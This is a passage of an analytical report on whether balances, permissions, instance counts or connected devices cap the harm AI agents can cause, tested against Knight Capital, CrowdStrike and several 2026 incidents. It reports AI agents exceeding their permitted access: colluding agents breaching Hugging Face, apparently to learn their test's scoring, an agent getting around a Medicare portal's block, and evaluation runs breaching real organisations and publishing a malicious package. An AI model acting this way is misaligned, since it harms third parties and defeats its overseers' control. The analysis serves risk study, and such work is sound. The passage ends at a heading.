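The Indian company Cashfree launched a wallet that works this way in November 2026. *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users* (Kawale, 2026) reports that users load money into it, set a budget and link an agent, which for now can only pay bills. The agent never receives the user's card or bank details. According to CIOL's *Cashfree Launches Wallet for AI Payments*, it can spend only the wallet's balance and pay only billers that Cashfree has verified. If a user loads $100 and the agent mistakenly keeps paying the same bill, the user loses at most $100.

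The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reports that the owner of an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave it $50,000 and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a digital token named after the agent and gave it 5% of all the tokens. In February 2026 another stranger asked the agent for a small sum to treat an uncle's tetanus, and it sent all of those tokens, worth about $250,000.

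The wallet's balance did limit how much the agent could give away, but the gift had raised that balance, so the agent gave away five times what its owner had put in. A reservoir also gains water from a river, but an engineer can estimate the inflow, and nobody could have predicted this gift. The dollar figure is also uncertain, since selling 5% of all the tokens at once would probably have lowered their price. Payments don't change the total number of tokens, but the price of a token can change, so an owner who wants a ceiling in dollars has to keep the wallet in dollars.

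Giving each agent its own wallet is expensive because most of the money sits idle. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared fund from which agents spend within limits set by their owners and enforced by software. In experiments, this cut idle money by 52% to 77%. For a thousand agents with $100 idle each, the total would fall from $100,000 to between $23,000 and $48,000. The agents' combined spending limits could then exceed the cash in the fund, so the paper also analyses how much the fund needs in reserve when many agents want to spend at once.

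### Borrowing and open positions

A broker may lend a trader several times the money in the account. With $10,000 from its owner and $90,000 from the broker, an agent can buy $100,000 of shares. If they fall by 30%, the owner loses the $10,000 and owes the broker another $20,000. The most this trade can lose is the $100,000 that the shares cost, because a share price can't fall below zero.

Short selling has no such ceiling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later has to buy the same number to return to the lender:

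loss = number of shares × (price when buying back − price when sold)

Selling 1,000 borrowed shares at $20 brings in $20,000. If the price rises to $100, buying them back costs $100,000, a loss of $80,000. The possible loss is unlimited because the share price has no upper limit. The broker can force the trader to buy the shares back early, but the price may jump past the level at which the broker meant to act.

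### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, built up both kinds of position by accident on 1 August 2012. The software responsible was an ordinary program, not an AI model, that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, explained the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

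Knight had written new code for the program, and a technician copied it to seven of the eight servers but missed the last. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old function on, so orders meant for the new code activated the old function on the eighth server. The function had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight's staff had moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting the function, which no longer stopped when an order was filled.

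In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The trades totaled more than 397 million shares, or almost 1.9 million per order. While looking for the cause, the staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then malfunctioned in the same way.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its gross exposure, the sum of the two, was $6.65 billion. Its net exposure, the difference between them, was $350 million. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), a quarterly report to investors, first put the loss at about $440 million. In its results for the next quarter, Knight Capital Group (2012) raised the figure to $461.1 million before tax.

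| Figure | Amount | Loss compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 212 customer orders, if they averaged $10,000 | $2.1 million | about 220 times |
| Knight's limit on the account that took the trades | $2 million | about 230 times |
| Net exposure | $350 million | 1.3 times |
| Knight's cash a month earlier | $365 million | 1.3 times |
| Shareholders' equity a month earlier | $1,497 million | 31% |
| Gross exposure | $6,650 million | 7% |

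The $10,000 average is an assumption, because the SEC describes the orders only as small. Even at $100,000 each, they would have totaled $21 million, less than a twentieth of the loss.

Net exposure was too low an estimate because it is a good guide only when prices move together. If every share had fallen by 10%, Knight would have lost $350 million on the shares it owned and gained $315 million on those it had sold short. But Knight's own orders moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%. It probably bought at prices its own buying had raised and sold at prices its own selling had lowered, then lost money when it reversed the trades.

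Shareholders' equity, the value of the company's assets minus its debts, was larger than the loss, but only because the staff stopped the program in time. Positions had been growing by about $148 million a minute. If that had continued and Knight had still lost 7% of their value, the loss would have used up the equity after about two and a half hours. Gross exposure was also larger than the loss, but the program created it during the event, so an inspector could not have measured it the night before.

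The account that took the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control. Staff relied on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. At the average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. If software had stopped trading at the limit, a 7% loss would have been about $140,000.

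Knight's past losses would also have been a poor guide to the possible harm. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data in live trading. Its loss ten months later was about 60 times larger.

### Losses that fall on other people

Knight survived by selling $400 million of preferred stock, convertible into about 73% of the company's ordinary shares. Knight said its brokerage subsidiaries had met their capital requirements throughout, although the SEC later referred to significant net capital problems. If the loss had exceeded the firm's equity, its lenders and trading partners would have borne the rest, so a company's equity caps what its shareholders can lose but not the total harm.

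Knight's orders also changed the prices that outsiders paid or received for the same stocks that morning. Some gained and others lost, and the $461 million does not include their losses.

Small payments can also lead to large losses. If a hospital's agent orders the wrong $40 part for a backup generator, the direct loss is $40, but patients may die in the next power cut, and no reserve fund could undo those deaths. Payments within a limit can also add to the danger, since an agent can use the money to rent computers and run more copies of itself.

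It may also be unclear whose money is at risk. Visa notes that if a malicious instruction redirects an agent's spending, the loss could fall on the user, the platform running the agent, the model's developer or the merchant. Existing law wasn't written for this kind of delegation. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that some banks plan to treat a customer who authorises an agent like one who lends a card to a friend, which would leave the customer with more of the losses.

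### Money the agent doesn't own

An agent can also take money that was never in its wallet. The password to an employer's bank account gives it access to the employer's balance, and a flaw in someone else's software may open other accounts without a password.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured this second route in a 2025 project for Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. They used smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and pay it out according to their code, without a person's approval. Their benchmark contains 405 contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. An agent had an hour to find a way to take money from a simulated copy of each contract.

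Ten AI models together succeeded on 207 of the 405 contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some of the models may have read about the older thefts during training. On contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, the three best models took up to $4.6 million. Xiao and colleagues also tried two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all these contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. The search was barely profitable, but a small spending limit would hardly have restricted it.

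Each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars at 2025 prices. The experiment shows that agents could reach large sums that belonged to other people, but it doesn't establish how much an agent that started with no money could take. The models are also a year old, and developers have since released more capable ones.

The size of a theft depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time. Among 48 contracts robbed in 2025, Xiao and colleagues found almost no relationship between code complexity and the amount lost (correlations between −0.02 and −0.10). One fairly simple contract lost $104 million. As with the reservoirs, the ceiling on a direct theft is therefore the total held in every place the agent can reach, and an analyst can easily overlook one. In one test, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus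 4.5 took $3.5 million because Opus went on to other pools of money with the same flaw, which an estimate based on the first pool alone would have missed.

### Which figure should an owner use?

An agent might pay a company's suppliers and buy foreign currency in advance for future bills. Its owner could describe the money under the agent's control with any of five figures.

| Measure | Example | What it limits | How the limit fails |
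|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | $2,000 | Payments from the wallet | Someone adds money, or the account allows credit |
| Spending limit | $500 a day | Speed of spending | Losses add up until someone notices |
| Credit line | $20,000 | Debt on the card | The agent opens other credit |
| Gross exposure | $400,000 | Losses on assets bought outright | Short positions, or new trades during the event |
| Reachable value | $3 million | Money the agent can take or send by mistake | The analyst misses an account, or the harm isn't financial |

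The balance and the credit line together let the agent spend $22,000. At $500 a day, spending it all would take 44 days, which gives the owner time to notice. A limit on each payment would be much weaker, because the agent could make any number of payments. Knight's router, for example, made most of its trades in small pieces.

A spending limit also doesn't control what the agent buys. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes that an agent can stay within a corporate card's limit and still exceed its authority to buy. If the company approves $500 for software and the agent spends it on gift cards, the money is gone even though the agent stayed within the limit.

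Reachable value is the best match for stored energy, because it counts what is in every account the agent could affect, whoever owns it. It is also the hardest to measure, because the analyst has to trace the agent's credentials and find the flaws in other people's software. The agent's balance is the easiest to read, but in this example it is less than a thousandth of the reachable value.

### What agents spend in 2026

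Most of the public data comes from x402, a system that lets a program pay for each use of a web service through a blockchain. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain research company TRM Labs, counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025. Much of this did not come from AI agents, because ordinary scripts can make the same payments. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of AI agents.

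Hodge estimates that agents moved only $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift was worth more than 20 times the higher figure, so monthly payments are a poor guide to how much a single wallet might hold. Hodge also warns that his tests may miss agents that pay the same service repeatedly.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, are more sceptical about the number of payments. An interested party can inflate it almost for free, because the company that processes each payment covers the network fee, and nothing on the blockchain identifies who controls a payment. Excluding known test payments, Visa counted 109.6 million payments worth $15.0 million up to April 2026. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give about 14 cents.

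There are also few agent wallets. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 20,922 registered agent identities that offered tools to other agents, but only 605 wallets linked to such services, of which 445 were active.

Card payments could soon matter more. Mint reported in November 2026 that Meta's Muse and other personal assistants had recently begun buying things with their users' credit cards. These purchases are still few, but the agents can spend up to the card's credit line, not just a wallet balance, unless something else restricts them. In some cases, the payments company Stripe sets a tighter limit by creating a virtual card for each purchase, capped at exactly the purchase price.

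JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents from using its customers' cards, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has put autonomous payment agents in its highest risk tier. But executives at other large banks told reporters that spotting and shutting off AI agents ranges from difficult to impossible. A bank can't add up the credit available to agents unless it knows which customers have given their cards to one.

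## Do the physical devices it is connected to cap the harm?

Among the five candidates, connected devices are the most like a depot full of propane. A moving car or a charged battery holds energy that an engineer can measure in joules before anything goes wrong. The program uses the devices' actuators to control when that energy is released and where it goes.

The measure extends the inequality for the reservoirs to every device the system can command:

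energy released ≤ Σ (Kᵢ + Sᵢ + Gᵢ)

Kᵢ is the kinetic energy of device i when the event begins. Sᵢ is the energy stored inside the device, for example in a battery or fuel tank. Gᵢ is energy held elsewhere that the device can release, such as the energy of the water behind a dam gate. If two gates open the same reservoir, the analyst counts its energy once. The analyst must list poisons separately, in kilograms.

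### A million cars

A 2-tonne car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) has a kinetic energy of

K = ½ m v² = ½ × 2,000 × 30² = 900,000 joules

or 900 kilojoules, equivalent to about 0.2 kilograms of TNT. A million such cars under one controller would carry 900 gigajoules, or about 215 tonnes of TNT. That is roughly twice the ceiling for the 10-tonne propane tank.

A limiter that held every car to 15 metres per second would cut the total to 54 tonnes, because energy rises with the square of speed. This applies Kletz's remedy of keeping less on site, provided the controller can't switch the limiter off.

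The cars' kinetic energy could somewhat exceed 215 tonnes of TNT, because a car can speed up by drawing on its battery. A 75 kilowatt-hour battery stores 270 megajoules, 300 times the car's kinetic energy, and a million full ones hold the equivalent of about 65,000 tonnes of TNT. Nearly all of that energy would go into driving, or at worst into fires that burn too slowly to cause a blast.

Neither total predicts deaths well. If 215 tonnes of TNT exploded in one place, EPA's formula puts the 1 psi distance at about 980 metres, which covers 3 square kilometres. If the same TNT were split into a million equal charges, the distance would be only about 10 metres from each charge, but the total area covered could be 300 square kilometres. Cars deliver their energy by hitting things, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to them directly, but the harm still depends on how the energy is divided and who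 is nearby. The same car may injure only its passengers if it leaves an empty road, but could kill many people if it hits a crowded bus stop.

Timing matters as much. If only 5% of the cars are moving when a fault occurs, the fleet's kinetic energy is equivalent to 11 tonnes of TNT instead of 215. If each car has a serious crash once in 50 years, independently of the others, a million cars have about 55 a day. A common-cause failure could make all the crashes happen in one afternoon, though the energy total would be the same.

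The controller could also do harm by stopping every car where it was. The cars' kinetic energy would fall to zero, but ambulances could not get through.

### Limits on a single robot

Engineers already set safety limits for individual machines. Robots that work beside people usually have no safety fence, according to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, so a worker may touch a moving arm. The international standard ISO 10218-2:2025 sets limits for such contacts. Force limits apply mainly where the contact area is large, as with the robot's arm, while pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on tools and workpieces. The standard distinguishes between clamping a worker's hand and pushing an upper arm aside. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision took over requirements for robots working alongside people from an earlier document, ISO/TS 15066.

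An engineer can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. The energy of the collision equals the energy that compresses the spring at the maximum permitted force F:

½ μ v² = F² / 2k

so v = F / √(μk). Here k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ (mu) combines the moving mass of the robot with the mass of the body part, 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body. Suppose F is 280 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre, the robot's moving mass is 10 kilograms and the person's torso is 40 kilograms. Then μ is 8 kilograms and the arm may move at 0.63 metres per second. If the arm picks up a 10-kilogram load, it has to slow to 0.48 metres per second. In both cases the collision delivers at most 1.6 joules, less than a five-hundred-thousandth of the car's kinetic energy.

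This kind of cap holds whatever the software does, so long as the software can't change it. The 2025 revision also sorts robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed, according to IDEC, which sells safety equipment. An inspector can measure all three without knowing what program will run on the robot. ANSI, the American standards body, lists new cybersecurity requirements and a test for maximum force among the changes.

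The cap limits the harm a robot can do by touching a person, but not the harm it can cause indirectly. A robot that stays within the cap could still tip a beaker of acid over someone, and ISO (2025) appears to exclude acids, molten metals and sites open to the public from the standard.

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Inspect Robots*, tested this gap with a two-armed robot controlled by six leading language models. They gave each model four dangerous instructions, 20 times each. Four of the models usually refused to stab a baby doll. But no model refused any of the other three instructions more than once in 20 trials: to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster, or a lithium power bank in a pot of water. Leet and colleagues counted refusals, so the results don't show how often the robot would have completed the tasks.

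The software clipped every command to the robot's operating limits. This prevents violent movements, but lifting a 400-gram can of compressed gas 20 centimetres onto a burner takes less than a joule. The burner and the gas would supply the rest of the energy that causes the harm.

### Language models operating equipment

Until recently, language models were too clumsy at controlling physical devices for this to matter much. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) describes giving several models control of simulated robots, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. On one set of arm tasks, the models completed at most 5.5%.

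Two months later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, let GPT-6 Astra, which had no training for the job, choose every movement of a pair of simulated arms. It succeeded in 22% of 2,100 attempts across 42 tasks, a better average than any of the 40 specialised robot systems on the same public leaderboard, though it had a slight advantage because it received extra text about each task. Astra did well on tasks that depended on understanding an instruction and badly on those that required precision.

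Zhang and colleagues had to stop testing Astra on real robots because it repeatedly issued unsafe commands. Some of these damaged the hardware, but nobody was hurt. In experiments for *LEASH* (2026), two weaker models, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, moved a real robot arm so unpredictably that they could have injured the operators, while stronger models were too cautious around people to be much use. Less capable software may therefore be more dangerous on the same robot, which is another reason to put the cap in the hardware. *LEASH* recommends setting strict limits on the machine before any large experiment.

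Agents are much better at operating industrial equipment. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a computer that reads a plant's sensors and commands its pumps, valves and heaters. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents network access to four commercial PLCs, each running simulated plants, and asked them to push a tank level or temperature into a dangerous range and keep it there for 30 seconds. Agents built on five models succeeded in 75 of 240 runs.

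GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs. It had completed fewer than 1% of Zhang and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, so a model's poor performance with a robot is little evidence of how much damage it could do through a PLC. In another 62 runs, agents changed a value that affected the plant but failed to reach or hold the dangerous state. The plants' automatic controls and safety trips often counteracted the agents' changes.

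No real plant was at risk, and the agents started with network access that an attacker would first have to obtain. But models newer than GPT-5.5 are already available. In a real plant, the most an agent could release would depend on what was in the tank, as it did in the English reactor accident.

### When the energy is somewhere else

PLCs show why the Gᵢ term usually dominates the sum. A motorised valve that a PLC controls on a gas pipeline might need 500 joules to turn. If opening it releases 10 kilograms of gas a second, at about 50 megajoules per kilogram, the gas leaked in an hour holds 1,800 gigajoules of chemical energy, twice the kinetic energy of the million cars. The pipeline keeps bringing more gas, so the limit depends on how soon someone closes another valve.

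A circuit breaker is harder to fit into the sum, because opening one stops energy from flowing. If that cuts off a town's heating in midwinter, people can die, but the sum would count the breaker as harmless because it released no energy.

Real attacks on water systems have worked in a similar way. In late July 2026 attackers targeted control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) reports that they briefly shut down the well and treatment plant in the town of Braham. *2026 State of the Internet* (Censys, 2026), from a company that scans the internet for connected devices, reports that attackers on US water systems that month changed passwords to lock operators out of their PLCs. Some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water and ran their equipment by hand for long periods. The damage came from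 the loss of a service. Censys does not link the attacks to AI agents, but an agent with the same access could cause the same loss.

Some of the equipment was probably missing from its owners' lists. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that operators, vendors and installers sometimes add mobile modems without recording them, so routine security scans may not include them. An analyst who added up the energy in the devices an agent was meant to control would miss a pump that the agent could reach through an unrecorded modem, and a list of the agent's permissions would omit it too.

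### Counting the machines

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, and manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, which do jobs such as moving goods around warehouses. The federation counts robots regardless of what software runs them, so the total doesn't show how many an AI agent could command.

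Driverless fleets are easier to assign to one controller. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wanted 8,000 by the end of the year. The table converts the robot and car counts into kinetic energy, assuming that each industrial robot has 200 kilograms of moving parts travelling at 2 metres per second and that each car weighs 2 tonnes and travels at 30 metres per second.

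| Devices | Number | Energy each | Total, in TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, 2025 | 5 million | 400 J | 0.5 tonnes |
| Waymo cars, October 2026 | 4,000 | 900 kJ | 0.9 tonnes |
| Waymo's reported target for the end of 2027 | 20,000 | 900 kJ | 4.3 tonnes |
| Imagined fleet under one controller | 1 million | 900 kJ | 215 tonnes |
| Gate on a one-cubic-kilometre reservoir | 1 | 490,000 GJ | 117,000 tonnes |

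The world's industrial robots carry less total kinetic energy than Waymo's fleet would at full speed, although they outnumber Waymo's cars by more than a thousand to one.

The figures for industrial controllers count devices but don't measure the energy each one controls. Censys found an average of about 134,000 industrial control hosts (computers or devices with their own internet address) open to the internet in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024. More than 40,000 were in the United States. A host might run a conveyor belt or a substation, and you can't tell which from its address.

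A device's address often doesn't reveal its owner either. About 70% of the hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where public records typically list the telephone company, which doesn't control the equipment. A regulator could therefore see a device without knowing whose inventory to add it to.

Counts by manufacturer are no more certain. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) reports that 74.6% of the exposed Rockwell controllers are in the United States, but Cheek warns that every count of these controllers differs.

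AI systems will likely be given access to more equipment by design. In August 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common framework for AI working with laboratory and factory equipment (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists*). A shared standard could make the inventory easier to compile if every connected device had to register, but it would also make the inventory larger.

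### People as actuators

An AI system can move machines without being connected to any. For example, a navigation app might send directions to a million human drivers. Its inventory would contain no connected devices, but the cars following its directions would carry the same 215 tonnes' worth of energy as the driverless fleet. The drivers can ignore a bad instruction, and most would refuse to drive into a river, but they would be much less likely to notice if the app sent them all towards the same burning forest road.

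Advice can also give people control over machines they couldn't otherwise use. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise tried to make a robot dog do various tasks. The team with access to Claude Opus 4.1 got more done, and faster, than the team with only the internet.

To include harm done through people, the analyst would also have to count everything the system's users can operate. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, that would include a large share of the world's cars, kitchens and factories. The resulting cap on harm would be valid but far too high to guide any decision.

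A chatbot would not need a connected device to help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, and the laboratory equipment stores very little energy. The pathogen's mass wouldn't give a ceiling either, because unlike a poison, a pathogen reproduces in the people it infects. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. The number of people who can catch the disease ultimately limits the outbreak, and inspecting the AI system or the laboratory would not measure that number.

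## Would any of these measures have predicted the damage in real incidents?

A single event that exceeds a proposed ceiling disproves it, so even a few well-documented incidents can test the five candidates. For each incident, we need to compare the values an inspector could have read the day before with the damage that followed. The incident with the clearest figures is a 2024 fault in ordinary software. Four others, all from 2026, involve AI agents.

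### A faulty update on 8.5 million computers

In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security program, which has deep access to the operating system of every computer it protects. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

The number of installed copies capped the direct damage that any fault in the update could cause. The update could crash only computers that already had the program, and a crashed copy could not spread to another computer. The most one copy could do, which Nagaraj and Lee call M, was therefore to disable one computer. CrowdStrike could have worked out the cap the day before by counting its customers' copies.

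The ceiling applied only to crashed computers. According to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*, the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. Microsoft attributed the wide impact to CrowdStrike's customers being large organisations that run critical services. A count of machines is enough to estimate the repair work. If each computer took a technician half an hour, 8.5 million would take 4.25 million hours, or about 2,100 people working full time for a year. The count doesn't help estimate the cost of the cancelled flights, because it gives an airline's computer the same weight as one in an empty office.

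### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which it did not intend to release, could break into software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, and METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how OpenAI's test scored their work.

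In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists what the agents reached between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of servers that engineers manage as one. They went from a single server to this level of access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

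Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, but it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data.

### Three smaller cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, broke into the systems of three real organisations. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 got into the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour.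 The package ran on 15 systems, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its network. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested models on simulated networks but deliberately gave them access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models and describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

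In June, OpenAI was training an agent to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the agent had a request blocked by a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance. The agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files. The portal held aggregated statistics and no individual patient records. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* describes its contents as non-sensitive.

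### The readings and the damage

The table gives what an inspector could have recorded for each case, with the damage in the last row.

| Measure | CrowdStrike update | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Does not apply | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Instances | At least 8.5 million copies | Tens of thousands of agents | 141,006 runs in total | 122 runs in total | Not disclosed |
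| Access the owner meant to give | Deep access to each computer | Internal software packages, sealed off from the internet | Simulated network only | Simulated network and open internet | Public information |
| Money | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, but one agent tried to get funds and failed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Physical devices | The computers themselves | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
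| Damage | 8.5 million computers crashed | 41 servers and four private repositories reached | Three organisations breached, package run on 15 systems | No real-world harm found | Non-public statistics opened |

Nobody published the training compute of any model in these cases, so they can't be used to test that measure directly. The little evidence available is discouraging. OpenAI describes its internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the internal model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, drove most of the attack. If scale is a rough guide to training compute, the two models had similar training compute but played very different parts, though this may be only because the internal model ran far more of the agents.

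Anthropic's three models also do not fit a simple pattern in which later, more capable models do more damage. Opus 4.7, the oldest, had the most serious impact and kept going after recognising that its target was real, while the newest model stopped when it recognised this. Anthropic cautions against reading much into three cases that it did not set up as an experiment.

The money column has one informative entry. The Mythos 5 agent that published the malicious package wanted a phone number to register an email account. It tried several ways of getting funds to pay for one, and when they all failed, it found a free email provider. A recorded balance of $0 would have been accurate, but the agent's package still ran on 15 systems. Knight Capital remains a better test of money as a ceiling on damage because its loss was financial.

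None of the published accounts of the four AI incidents mentions an agent moving physical equipment, so these cases leave the device measure untested.

### Did the permissions understate the reach?

In the OpenAI, Anthropic and Medicare cases, the access the owner meant to allow did not include the place where the damage happened. An inspector who trusted records of that intended access would have expected no harm there.

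Anthropic's record of what its models could reach was wrong from the start. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. An inspector could have found this by trying to load a web page from inside the environment. Correcting the record would have changed the reach from a few simulated machines to nearly the whole public internet, but a figure that large would not have been much use for predicting damage. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they had the same reach, and it found no real-world harm.

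OpenAI's record was much harder to get right. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity from the same type of test, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service that supplied their software packages. The company took the service offline, closed the routes the agents had used, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By 9 July agents had reached the public internet through a different, previously unknown flaw, so even a careful audit on 7 July would have been out of date within two days.

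The agents then gained more access on 10 July, when one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the rest. A list of the access OpenAI had granted could not have included these credentials, because they belonged to other people. To count everything the agents could access, an analyst would have had to search the internet for every exposed credential. Two days later an agent used another credential to list about 54 destinations on Hugging Face's network, though OpenAI describes the agents entering only a few.

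The Medicare portal's permissions also failed to stop the agent, but its contents limited the harm, because an agent that opened every file there would have obtained only statistics. The number of records in a database sets the same kind of limit. An official could have determined the portal's limit beforehand by checking what it stored.

That ceiling depends on where the analyst draws the boundary, as it does for a propane tank that stands next to another tank. If the portal had given access to a system holding patients' records, the inventory would have included those records too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network.

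The analyst also has to count all the records a company holds, which can cover more people than it currently serves. Cyprus Mail's list of earlier Australian breaches includes one in 2022 at Medibank, a health insurer that covers about one-sixth of Australians, or roughly 4 million people. The breach compromised the data of 9.7 million people because Medibank had kept the records of former customers. An inventory based on the number of people it insured would have missed more than half of those affected.

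CrowdStrike's permissions accurately showed what its program could reach because the program could not seek more access. It did the same thing on every computer, whereas the agents kept looking for other routes when one was closed.

### Did more instances mean more harm?

If each instance could do about the same amount of damage, the number of machines affected would rise in proportion to the number of instances. CrowdStrike's update crashed one computer per affected copy. At Hugging Face, the 700 agents in the attack reached 41 servers, about one for every 17 agents. One run by Mythos 5 put a package on 15 systems. Crashes and unauthorised access are different harms, but even so, no single value of M fits all three cases. One reason is that a count of instances leaves out the package, which was an ordinary program.

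The number of agents may have affected the likelihood of the attack more than its severity. If each agent had one chance in 1,000 of finding a way into Hugging Face, the chance that at least one of 700 succeeded would be about 50%. Because the agents shared what they found, one success was enough to give the others access. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to one instance of the internal model.

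The agents also acted far below their maximum rate. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a reconstruction by Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions in an attack that lasted about two days. At 90 actions an hour each, the illustrative rate for an agent working at 50 tokens a second, 700 agents could have taken that many in 17 minutes. Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover, so the true total was probably higher, but it would need to be well over a hundred times higher for the agents to have been near their maximum rate.

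The attack gives a rough check on the epidemic model of corrupted agents. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. For an outbreak to reach 90% of a group, Nagaraj and Lee's equation requires a branching ratio of

β = −ln(1 − 0.9) / 0.9 ≈ 2.6

so each agent would have drawn in two or three others. The fit is loose because all the agents could read the same board, whereas the model assumes that corruption passes from one agent to another. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never found the board. If there were at least 10,000 of them, no more than 7% took part in the attack, so the separation between agents still limited the numbers even though it had failed.

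A count of agents from the first day would soon have been too low, because OpenAI launched more on 10 and 11 July, while the activity was under way, and many of them found the board. A count of the instances running at one moment would also miss help from agents that had already stopped. On 19 July a different OpenAI model recovered keys and code that agents from the earlier runs had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site that later agents found and used.

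### What stopped each event

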